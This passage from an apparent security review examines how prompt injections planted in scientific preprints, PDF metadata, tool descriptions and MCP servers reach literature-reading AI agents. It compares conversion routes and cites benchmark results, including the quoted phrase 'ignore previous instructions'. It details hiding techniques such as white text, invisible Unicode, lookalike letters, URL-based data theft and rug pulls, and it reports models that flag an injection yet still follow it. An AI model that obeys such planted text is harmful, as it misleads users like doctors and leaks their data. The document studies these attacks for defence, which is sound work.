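Cost is one reason developers don't render everything. Foppiano and colleagues estimate that GROBID can process a million papers for $205 to $272, depending on the type of paper. For olmOCR, which reads page images with an AI model, they estimate $11,050 to $12,823, or about 50 times as much. On materials science papers, olmOCR made fewer word errors than GROBID. But Foppiano and colleagues warn that a model reading an image can make up text, especially in gene names and chemical formulas. In a paper about a drug, that could put the wrong compound in the record even without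 an attacker.

OCR software may also read very faint text that a person would miss. This is presumably why *PhantomLint* (2025), a tool that looks for hidden instructions by comparing a file's text with OCR output, first blurs areas of low contrast. Without such a step, pale grey text on a white page could be invisible to the reader and still end up in the record.

### The four plants, route by route

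The table shows what happens to each planted instruction in the drug X preprint. "Tested" means that someone has tried a similar instruction, though not necessarily with the tool a particular literature service uses. "Inferred" means that the result follows from how the conversion works.

| Plant | Details typed in by the author | Publisher XML | Text extracted from the PDF | OCR of page images |
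|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text | Dropped, because nobody copies it from the file (inferred) | Depends on the file the conversion starts from (inferred) | Moved into an ordinary field (tested) | Dropped, because it doesn't show on the page (tested) |
| Instruction in the PDF's keywords | Dropped, unless the author also types it into the form (inferred) | Probably dropped, because the journal collects its own keywords (inferred) | No effect on chatbots (tested), but a literature service could copy it into the record (inferred) | Dropped, because it doesn't show on the page (inferred) |
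| Sentence in the abstract | Kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept (tested with other visible text) | Kept (tested with other visible text) |
| False table | Table dropped, but the abstract may repeat its claim (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept, possibly in the wrong place (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |

GROBID might put the false table in the wrong place because it is poor at finding tables, and the table's numbers can end up in the surrounding paragraphs. Foppiano and colleagues tested GROBID on four collections, where it scored between 0.16 and 0.67 out of 1 for detecting tables. Adding a component that locates tables in an image of the page raised the score to at least 0.93, so better software would deliver the false result more clearly.

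One service can use several of these routes. DeepXiv-SDK converts the PDF only when a paper has no HTML version, so the same line of white text could remain in one preprint's record and be missing from another's. An agent that saw only the abstracts could not tell that the records differed.

### What conversion can't remove

The instruction in the abstract reaches the agent by every route because it is a normal part of the paper. Rendering doesn't remove visible text, and selecting fields would remove the instruction only if the record left out the abstract, which is the field an agent needs most.

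A JSON record can still contain invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some with no visible shape, such as the zero-width space. Some have legitimate uses in languages such as Persian and Hindi, but an author can also use invisible characters to break up a suspicious word so that a filter misses it, or to encode a whole message. They are valid in a JSON string, so an author can paste them into the deposit form along with the abstract. OCR would remove them, but a record built from the form never goes through OCR.

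A service can strip these characters, but only if its developers add a step to do so. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that search the web, includes such a step among its optional defences. It first applies a standard Unicode conversion called NFKC, which replaces many unusual forms of a character with the normal one, and then deletes control characters. NFKC wouldn't reverse the swap of Latin letters for Cyrillic lookalikes that Collu and colleagues used in one of their hidden instructions, because they are separate letters in Unicode. A service would need a separate list of lookalikes to catch it.

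A false result is the hardest kind of planted text to deal with, because it contains no instruction and is not hidden. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* found that even one misleading document could still be dangerous in AI search systems that check a second time which results are most relevant. The misleading documents in the study were convincing, readable text, so nothing in them would cause a converter to remove them.

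Converting a paper to JSON can make false claims more believable by removing clues that they are false. In the preprints about bixonimania, the invented eye condition, the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. A person who opened the preprints might have noticed this, but a record with only the title, authors and abstract would omit it.

*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* gives a similar example, in which an equipment manual stated a pressure limit outside the main text of a Word file, such as in the footer. Extraction tools that read only the main text missed the limit, so the model's summary left it out. The paper points out that such an omission is harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing in the answer suggests that something is missing.

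Retracted papers could have the same problem. Journals often mark a retraction with a large stamp across each page or a notice at the top. But according to Ma and colleagues, chatbots commonly delete headers and watermarks from uploaded PDFs, and the component that Foppiano and colleagues added to GROBID discards headers and footers on purpose. This keeps the journal's name from interrupting sentences in ordinary papers, but in a retracted paper it could remove the warning and keep the finding. A record made before the retraction would have no warning, so the agent would depend on the service to update it.

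### One record for many agents

When agents browse, each application converts the PDF with its own software. Ma and colleagues found that hidden text that works on ChatGPT may fail on Kimi, so an attacker can't be sure of reaching every reader. A literature service converts the paper once and gives everyone the same result. DeepXiv-SDK adds new arXiv papers every day, usually within 24 hours, and its MCP connector, Python package and command-line tool all use the same stored records. Europe PMC likewise offers the JATS versions of authors' manuscripts through its programming interface and as bulk downloads.

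If a planted instruction survives that one conversion, it reaches every agent that requests the paper. The attacker can look up the paper on the service to check whether it worked, and post a revised version if it didn't. An attacker could even use a test PDF to find out which software a service uses. Liu and Ming made a four-page PDF that produced different text in each of the 16 tools they studied. A service's own cleaning of the text could blur these differences, so the test might identify only the type of tool.

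On the other hand, a service that removes a hidden instruction protects every agent that uses it, including those whose developers have never thought about hidden text. It can also afford better methods. At Foppiano and colleagues' prices, reading a paper with olmOCR costs just over one cent. An application that converts papers again for every user might not want to pay that, but it is very little for a service whose record thousands of agents will read. The service also has the original PDF, so unlike an agent that receives only the JSON, it can look for white or off-page text before flattening destroys the evidence.

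A single cleaning rule wouldn't be enough. Ma and colleagues tried several on 12 papers, with Doubao as the chatbot. Deleting text drawn in an invisible mode completely stopped the instructions hidden underneath normal lines, but those in tiny type still worked in at least half of the papers. Deleting text in unusually small fonts stopped the instructions in tiny type but not those underneath normal lines.

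Fixing the service's own record also doesn't fix copies that people have already downloaded in bulk. DeepXiv-SDK stores each paper's source file type and extraction time, so a developer who learned that the PDF converter had been letting white text through could at least work out which records to replace.

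## What do tests of different formats and interfaces show?

The software that converts a paper determines whether a planted instruction reaches the model, but the instruction's format could also affect whether the model follows it. An instruction in a JSON field might look more like data than the same words on a web page, or it might look more trustworthy because a tool returned it. Several teams have tested this by giving models the same attacks in different formats or through different interfaces, including MCP. They mostly used web pages, emails and databases, so the results apply only indirectly to an agent reading papers on drug X.

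### Planted instructions on the open web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues measured how often people plant instructions on ordinary websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then removed innocent matches, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

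| Where the instruction was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers (technical notes that a server sends along with a page) | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the source code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

A record built from an author's deposit form would contain none of the headers or comments. But people already plant instructions in JSON. The structured data row includes 1,716 injections in JSON objects, most of them in descriptions that websites write for search engines. A literature service that built its records from such descriptions would copy the instructions too.

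Few of these injections resemble an attack on a literature agent. More than half were instructions for AI systems to output garbage, such as random numbers, and many others were meant to protect personal data or expose bots. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 502 demands for positive reviews, and only 13 were meant to steal data. In the Common Crawl sample, website operators planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Outside contributors, such as people posting job adverts, planted 18%, and they are the closest equivalent to authors on a preprint server.

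The true number is probably higher, because searching for known phrases misses unusual wording, as Lin's search for manipulated manuscripts did. Planted text can also last a long time, since 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

### One hundred injections in four formats

The same team tested whether a page's format affects how often models follow injected instructions. They picked 100 different injections at random, took a page containing each one, and had 13 models summarise every page in four formats. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

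| Format | What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's words, with the markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | An outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The source code and the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think markup helps because it shows that someone hid the text. A model that sees a style rule hiding a paragraph in the source code can work out that human visitors aren't meant to see it, but in plain text the same paragraph looks like any other. Flattening a PDF removes the same kind of clue.

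Failed runs make the comparison less clear. HTML and raw responses are long, and many exceeded the smaller models' input limits. Khodayari and colleagues warn against treating the low rates of following instructions in these formats as resistance, because a model that fails before it answers can't follow an instruction. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only slightly, to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses. But the small models, which were the easiest to fool and followed 8% of the instructions in plain text, also failed most often, so the remaining runs come disproportionately from stronger models.

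The snapshot had few errors, which makes it a better comparison with plain text. However, the team doesn't report checking whether each instruction was still present in each format. A snapshot is based on what the browser displays, so it may have left out some hidden instructions. In that case, the format filtered out those instructions, and the models didn't have to recognize that they were hidden. Likewise, an instruction in a server's headers would reach the model only in the raw response. If some of the 100 instructions were missing from the plain text, models followed more than 3.9% of those that remained.

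The experiment tested web page markup, so the abstract's statement that "structured representations reduce compliance" does not directly support using JSON records. A JSON record of a paper has named fields but usually lacks the colour, size and position of the original text. Khodayari and colleagues consider these visual details important, and without them a JSON record is closer to plain text than to HTML.

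The strongest models rarely obeyed the injected instruction. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, followed it in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the injection in a quarter of the runs. Nearly all the injections collected from the web were crude attempts to replace the user's task, which current models often recognise. In six runs, however, a model identified the malicious instruction and still followed it.

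### Attacks through tools and files

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had no browser and worked only through tool calls. They used software to build 28 simulated environments with 512 tools, such as tools for reading messages or updating records.

The attacking software looked for free-text fields that an attacker could change and the agent would later read, such as comments and email bodies. It skipped restricted fields, such as IDs and timestamps, and added an instruction to one of the free-text fields. In a paper's record, the same procedure would probably add the instruction to the abstract.

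Mou and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the agent read them early in its task and when they came near the end of a tool's output. The order of the fields in a paper's record could therefore affect the risk, although they did not test papers.

The style of the attack also made a large difference. GPT-5 carried out the planted action in 1% of cases with the least effective style of attack and 59% with the most effective. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range was 4% to 63%. These agents got all their information from tools, so avoiding web pages did not keep them safe.

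*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) compared attacks delivered as text with attacks delivered as files, in 7,280 runs each. The attacks fully succeeded in 5.1% of the text runs and 6.2% of the file runs. This difference is small, and text attacks worked better through some channels, so it is a poor reason to choose one route over another.

### Detecting an attack in different views

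Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built the largest collection of attacks in matching formats. (This Chen is not the Chen behind StruQ.) Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The team kept the wording of each injection but rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

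Every page comes in four views: HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), a screenshot, and an accessibility tree (the page outline that browsers build for screen readers). Chen and colleagues asked models whether each page contained an injection. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

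| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 91.3 | 91.6 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.7 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 84.9 | 84.4 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80.0 | 79.5 | 83.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.0 | 71.8 | 78.4 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 64.8 |

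BrowseSafe-Guard is a pair of small models that the team trained for this task, one for text and one for screenshots. No view was best for every model. The strongest general models scored about the same in all three text views. The weaker ones varied more, and GPT-5.4 nano's score fell by half on screenshots.

Markdown made the models miss more of the subtler attacks, such as those that gave the model a new role or claimed that a new tool was available. Detection of these fell by 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points for blunt instructions to ignore earlier ones. This matters because many literature services convert papers to Markdown or a similar format.

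False alarms were common. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about one in 25 but missed more attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) shows that formatting alone can cause false alarms. In one test, PIGuard, an injection detector, wrongly flagged 20% of clean tool outputs. When the researchers removed the field names, leaving only the values, it wrongly flagged 6.7% and still found about three-quarters of the attacks. But when they set its threshold to flag only 1% of clean outputs, it found just 3% of the attacks, even without the field names.

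### Why this benchmark can't measure filtering

Chen and colleagues kept a pair of pages only if the injection appeared in all four views. When a view lost the injection, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again, discarding the pair after three failures. This is a sensible way to compare how well models read the same words in different formats. But it removes the effect that matters most for a paper's record, which is that some formats leave out the planted text.

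Of the 54,946 pages that reached this stage, 27% dropped out. These probably include many of the cases where conversion would have protected the agent. But the 27% isn't an estimate of how many injections conversion would remove, because a pair could also fail if its clean page looked suspicious.

The check may also have been imperfect. The benchmark labels 586 injections as being in hidden text and 246 as being in HTML comments, neither of which should be visible in a screenshot. But these labels might describe where an injection was before the team moved it.

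### Recognising an attack and resisting it

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave 15 of the models a user's task to carry out on each attacked page. They counted a model as following the injection if it moved at all towards the planted instruction, for example by partly changing its answer or attempting a tool call. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model had correctly flagged it when asked to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5.

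These results suggest that a developer can't judge an agent's safety by asking its model to spot injections. They aren't broken down by view, so they don't show whether a model follows injected instructions more often when it reads HTML or Markdown.

### When the attacker can revise the text

Chen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on seven agents, using 1,024 tasks. They first tried the original injection. If it failed, one model analysed why and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal.

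| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | Revised, goal was to change the answer | Revised, goal was to change the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
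| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The low rates in the first column are a poor guide to how an agent will handle a determined attacker. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate against the original injections, but revised ones succeeded against it in almost two-thirds of tasks.

The last two columns matter most for literature agents. Attacks that change the state make the agent do something with a lasting effect, such as altering a file or sending a message, while attacks that change the answer only affect what the agent tells the user. Claude Sonnet 5 was about five times as vulnerable to attacks on its answer as to attacks on the state (40.57% against 7.90%). An agent that summarises the evidence on drug X has an answer as its main output, so current models are most vulnerable to the attacks that matter most for its task.

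The attackers in this test had advantages that a preprint author might not have. They knew the user's task and could watch the same agent fail up to 63 times. A preprint author could practise on a public chatbot, but wouldn't know the doctor's question.

BrowseSafe-Guard slowed attacks on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but didn't stop them. The guard replaced any page it flagged with a notice that the page was blocked. It reduced the success rate from 79% to 60% when attackers had 8 attempts, and from 94% to 84% when they had 64. For attacks on the answer, the rate after 64 attempts was still 91%. The guard also blocked some clean pages, so the agent completed 91% of ordinary tasks, down from 98%.

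### Tool calls, code and screens

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with scenarios for three kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that called tools, 3.13% on agents that used a computer through screenshots, and 2.51% on coding agents. The attacks on tool-calling agents were in fields of the tools' results, where an author's abstract would also appear.

Tool calls appeared to be the most dangerous of the three, but the scenarios also differed in their tasks and harmful actions. The tool-calling agents handled tasks in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance, and received results that the organisers had prepared in advance or simulated with a model. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these looked more like the models' safety training, which could explain the lower rate in coding.

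The order of risk also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when it used a computer (16.2%) as when it called tools (8.9%), and Claude Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable with a computer (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%). The competition therefore doesn't show that tool calls are riskier than browsing. The organisers plan to use more real MCP tools next time.

### MCP against direct tool calls

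Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested whether MCP itself makes attacks more successful. They ran 847 attack scenarios, most of them adapted from two existing benchmarks, on three models. In one version of each test, the model used its tools through MCP servers, and in the other it called equivalent functions directly. They kept the tools and the planted text the same and added a delay to the direct calls to match MCP's.

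| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted in content that a server retrieves | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Server sends its own prompt to the user's model | not possible | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

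According to the bottom row, MCP doubled the attack success rate. There are several reasons to doubt that this is true of literature agents. If it were, connecting one to a paper database through MCP would be more dangerous than connecting it with custom code.

The two largest MCP rates come from attacks that need a malicious server. An agent with one honest literature server mainly faces the attack in the first row, whose success rate rose from 31.2% to 47.8%. Maloyan and Namiot report the same 47.8% for a setup with only one server, so interference between servers can't explain the increase.

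The paper identifies flaws in the protocol: servers can claim abilities that nobody has checked, prompts from a server can look like prompts from the user, and nothing separates one server from another. These flaws don't explain why a model would obey a sentence in a document more often when the document arrives through MCP, because the tool's output ends up in the model's input in both versions. The MCP software might have laid out the results differently, which could affect the model, but the paper doesn't show the exact text the models received.

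The test of their proposed defence, AttestMCP, has a similar problem. This extension to the protocol adds server certificates, authenticated messages, and a request for the user's permission before data moves between servers. It reduced the attack success rate in the first row from 47.8% to 18.4%, but Maloyan and Namiot state that it doesn't address malicious content from a single authorised server. A certificate can prove which server sent an abstract, but it doesn't remove malicious instructions from the text. So either something else differed between the tests or the measurements are unreliable.

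The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the abstract, Maloyan and Namiot report that MCP increases success rates by 23–41%, but elsewhere they give the range as 7 to 15 points, and the smallest increase in the table is 16.6 points. The overall rate for direct calls is the simple average of the three rows above it, but the same calculation for MCP gives 53.7%, or 57.1% with the fourth attack included, not the reported 52.8%. They may have weighted the MCP rows by the number of scenarios, but then the two overall rates aren't comparable.

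Finally, the experiment is out of date. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, and the paper analyses a December 2024 version of MCP that later versions have replaced.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, got the opposite overall result. They tested 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, and attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with direct function calls and 62.6% with MCP. The attacks included prompt injection and traditional software attacks, such as malformed JSON and attempts to overload the system. Direct calls were more vulnerable to the software attacks, while MCP was more vulnerable to attacks aimed at the model.

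That last result agrees with Maloyan and Namiot's but only weakly supports it. Gasmi and colleagues included attackers who could change the user's request or the system's instructions, which a preprint's author can't do. Their overall rates also depend on their mix of attacks, so a test with more malformed JSON and fewer planted instructions would make MCP look better.

Both papers compare MCP with another way of calling tools. Neither tests an agent with a browser, so they don't show whether a literature agent would be safer if it stopped browsing.

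### The missing experiment

Searches of arXiv for work since June 2025 found no test that compares MCP with PDF browsing on scientific papers. The closest studies are the peer-review experiments by Keuper and by Sahoo and colleagues. Both gave the models every paper as Markdown, so neither measures the effect of format.

A simple comparison between an agent with a browser and an agent with an MCP server would be hard to interpret. The two routes deliver different parts of a paper, and they also present the text differently. Let $a$ be the probability that a planted instruction arrives in the model's input, and let $f$ be the probability that the model follows it once it has arrived. The success rate of the attack is then

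$$s = a \times f.$$

Suppose a PDF reader delivers every instruction and the model follows 4% of them, so $s$ is 4%. An MCP tool could reduce $s$ to 2% by dropping half of the instructions or by making the model half as likely to follow each one. The results would look the same, but if authors moved their instructions to the abstract, only the second kind of protection would still work.

To separate the two effects, an experiment could use the same papers in four ways:

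| | Presented as plain text | Presented as JSON from an MCP tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Full text extracted from the PDF** | Ordinary PDF reading | The PDF's text inside an MCP result |
| **The database's record of the paper** | The record's words without the field names | The ordinary MCP route |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of selecting parts of the paper, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the format. A fifth version could give the model images of the pages, as some PDF readers do.

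The researchers would need a few hundred open-access papers on questions with well-established answers. They would make a clean copy of each paper and several altered copies. Each altered copy would contain one planted change, such as white text, an instruction in the file's metadata, a sentence in the abstract or a false result. They would keep the copies on a private server so that the altered papers didn't mislead anyone else. The model, the user's question and the agent's other tools would stay the same throughout.

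For every run, the researchers would save the exact text the model received and check whether it contained the planted text. This would measure $a$ directly. To measure $f$, people who didn't know which version the agent had read would compare its answer with the answers it gave after reading the clean copies. They would also judge the quality of each summary, because a tool that returned only titles would resist most attacks but be useless to a doctor.

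The experiment would have to be fairly large, because attacks rarely succeed against good models. Reliably telling a 4% success rate from a 2% one takes about 1,150 runs for each version, and more if the researchers reuse the same papers many times.

Using fixed planted instructions would also make MCP look safer than it is, because an author who knows that agents read database records has no reason to rely on white text. In a second round, attackers should therefore get the same number of attempts on each route to revise their instructions, with feedback from earlier failures, as in BrowseSafe++.

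In a final round, the agents would search for papers themselves instead of receiving them from the researchers. The browsing agent would also read search results, publishers' pages and adverts, while the MCP agent would read tool descriptions and other authors' abstracts.

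## Which risks go and which arrive when MCP replaces browsing?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, but we can still compare what each kind of agent exposes to an attacker. The table does this for three agents that could summarise the evidence on drug X, using Manadhata and colleagues' three categories: methods, channels and untrusted data items. The first agent controls a browser logged in to the doctor's accounts. The second has only a simple program that downloads PDFs from one archive and extracts their text. The third has one MCP server, whose tools can search a literature database and read its records but can't change anything.

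| | Logged-in browser | PDF downloader | One read-only literature server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | Loading pages, running their scripts, following links and redirects, filling in forms, opening PDFs | Downloading a file, extracting its text | Listing the server's tools, calling them, parsing the JSON |
| **Channels** | Connections to any website, including ones where the doctor has an account | A connection to one archive | A connection to one MCP server |
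| **Untrusted data** | Search results, web pages, adverts, cookies, PDFs | PDFs, including their hidden text and metadata | Tool descriptions, records, error messages |
| **Privileges** | Anything the doctor can do on those websites | Reading public papers, saving files | Reading public papers |

The MCP agent has a much smaller attack surface than the browser agent, but so does the agent with the downloader, which doesn't use MCP.

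### What goes when the browser goes

A browser runs the scripts on a publisher's page, including those from advertisers. An MCP client only parses JSON, so it treats a script in a paper's record as text. A browser also follows links and redirects, so one hostile page can lead the agent to another. A paper search takes search terms instead of a web address, so the MCP agent can't use it to follow a link in an abstract.

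The possible harm depends most on whether the agent can use the doctor's accounts. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that an agent in a browser can act within the user's logged-in session. A planted instruction could then make it submit a form or send a message as the doctor, but the literature server has no tool for either.

Attackers can also steal data through web addresses. They plant an instruction in a paper for the agent to open a page on their website and add a patient's name to the end of the address. The page doesn't need to exist, because the request itself delivers the name. The attack fails if the agent has no tool that opens web addresses. The model could still put the name in its search terms, but those go to the operator of the literature server, not the attacker.

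A malformed PDF can exploit a bug in a PDF reader to run code on the user's computer. If a literature service converts the PDFs, the malformed file reaches the service's computers instead. That protects the user's computer, but an attacker who took over the service this way could change the records it sends to every agent.

The next table shows which of these risks the plain downloader also avoids.

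| Risk | Does the downloader avoid it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Page scripts | Yes | Having no browser |
| Redirects and arbitrary links | Yes, if it refuses every address outside the archive | Having no tool that opens arbitrary addresses |
| Forms and logged-in sessions | Yes | Having no access to the accounts |
| Leaks through web addresses | Yes, with the same limit on addresses | Having no tool that opens arbitrary addresses |
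| Flaws in local PDF software | No | Having someone else convert the PDF |

Narrow permissions therefore account for every safety gain except protection from PDF bugs. That protection comes from converting the file elsewhere, which a literature service could also do through an ordinary web API, so the protocol itself removes none of the five risks.

MCP makes narrow permissions easier to set up. Each tool has a name and a list of arguments, so a hospital could allow the paper search and block everything else. Since the July 2026 version, the tool's name also appears in a header of each web request, where a gateway can check it without reading the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Such a rule is harder to write for a browser, whose basic actions are clicking and typing. A browser agent can still be restricted, and Chrome's guidance recommends limiting it to the websites its task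 requires.

But a developer can also build an MCP server with very broad permissions. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a server for GitHub that could read and write in all of a user's code repositories, public and private. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private files into a public repository without the user noticing. The NSA also quotes a warning from MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

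### The gains in accuracy and cost

A developer might choose MCP over browsing for reasons other than security. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a graphics card. They compared four ways of using the shops:

- The HTML agent clicked through the shops' web pages.
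- The retrieval (RAG) agent searched an index of the same pages, from which software had already removed the menus and markup.
- The MCP agent called each shop's own search and checkout tools.
- The NLWeb agent sent plain-English questions to the shops, which replied with JSON in a shared vocabulary.

The table gives the averages for four models, with F1 scores for how closely each agent's list of products matched the correct one.

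| Agent | F1 score | Tasks completed exactly | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| Retrieval | 0.77 | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

MCP did clearly better than browsing, using 42% fewer tokens and cutting the waiting time to about a fifth. The retrieval agent did slightly better than MCP, with a third of its tokens. The MCP servers searched the same kind of index as the retrieval agent, so most of the gain probably came from a good search index rather than the protocol. MCP did worse than browsing on vague requests, such as finding a keyboard suitable for working away from home (0.59 against 0.63). A doctor's question about the evidence on a drug may be closer to a vague request like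 this than to a search for a named product.

Steiner and colleagues didn't attack any of the agents, so these figures can't show which one is safest. They built the shops themselves, so no stranger could have planted anything in them. The results also may not apply to papers, because the median product description was only 573 characters long and agents don't weigh evidence the same way they compare products. Reading fewer tokens does leave an attacker fewer places to hide an instruction, and Chrome recommends limiting untrusted text for this reason, but one sentence in an abstract is still enough to hold an instruction.

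### Poisoned tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's name, description or schema. For example, the description of a paper-search tool might contain an instruction to include the contents of a private file in the search terms.

A preprint's author can't poison a server's tool descriptions, because the server's operator writes them. The attacker has to run a server or break into one, which usually takes more effort than posting a paper. But a poisoned description reaches everyone who connects to the server, whatever they search for.

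*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 such attacks on 18 models and 12 frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents. Most of the attacks were in tool descriptions, but some were elsewhere, such as in tool results. Each agent had a legitimate server with five working tools and a malicious server. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and recorded everything it received.

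The attacks succeeded in 2,113 tests (22.9%). In 65% of these cases, the strongest evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23%, the agent had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12%, the server had received a secret. Confirmed theft therefore happened in under 3% of all tests.

Attack success rates varied widely by model. Attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5. Only 8 of 530 succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223 cases and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified an attack as prompt injection but carried it out anyway. The same gap between recognising and resisting attacks appeared in BrowseSafe++.

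The choice of framework made little difference to attack success rates, which were between 23% and 26% for nine of the twelve. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any framework's code. They also tried scanning tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, which caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. They sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected them all.

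Finished applications vary in their safeguards. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and found that five did not check tool descriptions for malicious content. Some clients asked the user to approve each tool call, but the user had to scroll sideways to see the full arguments, so an attacker could hide stolen data off-screen.

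Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment can't really support this, because they used the same model in six of the seven clients. Shaikh and Montaruli varied the model and found a range of almost 50 percentage points.

It isn't clear how many real servers have poisoned descriptions. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. A suspicious description doesn't prove malice, though, because some developers write forceful instructions just to make the model use their tool properly.

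### Look-alike and compromised servers

With several PubMed servers to choose from, a doctor could easily install the wrong one. Software can also mix up their tools. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server, but two servers can both offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that clients add something to the name to tell the tools apart, but warns against using the server's name, because another server could have the same one.

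The NSA describes systems that automatically looked up tool names in public registries. Attackers could get these systems to load malicious code by giving it the same name as a real tool. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time with the Pydantic AI framework, compared with 23% to 26% for most frameworks. They attribute the lower rate to Pydantic AI rejecting duplicate tool names. But an attacker can still use a similar name.

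An attacker can also take over an honest developer's server. The NSA's example is a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, that let an attacker run code by sending the program specially written messages. The flaw had been fixed by version 0.14.1. An attacker who got into a developer's computer this way might be able to change the server, and with it the results it sends to every agent.

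### Descriptions that change after approval

A rug pull is an attack in which a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, includes versions in which the operator rewrites a tool's description, alters its code or redirects its traffic to another server. Clients at the time didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

The NSA describes a demonstration of the attack in which researchers connected a client to a genuine server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server had a harmless tool description when the user installed it, but switched to a hostile one after its second use. The new description made the agent fetch the user's WhatsApp messages through the genuine server and expose them. The user got no notice and gave no approval.

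A flaw in Cursor called MCPoison had a similar cause. According to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), an attacker could change an MCP server's configuration after the user had approved it once, and then run code on the user's computer at any time.

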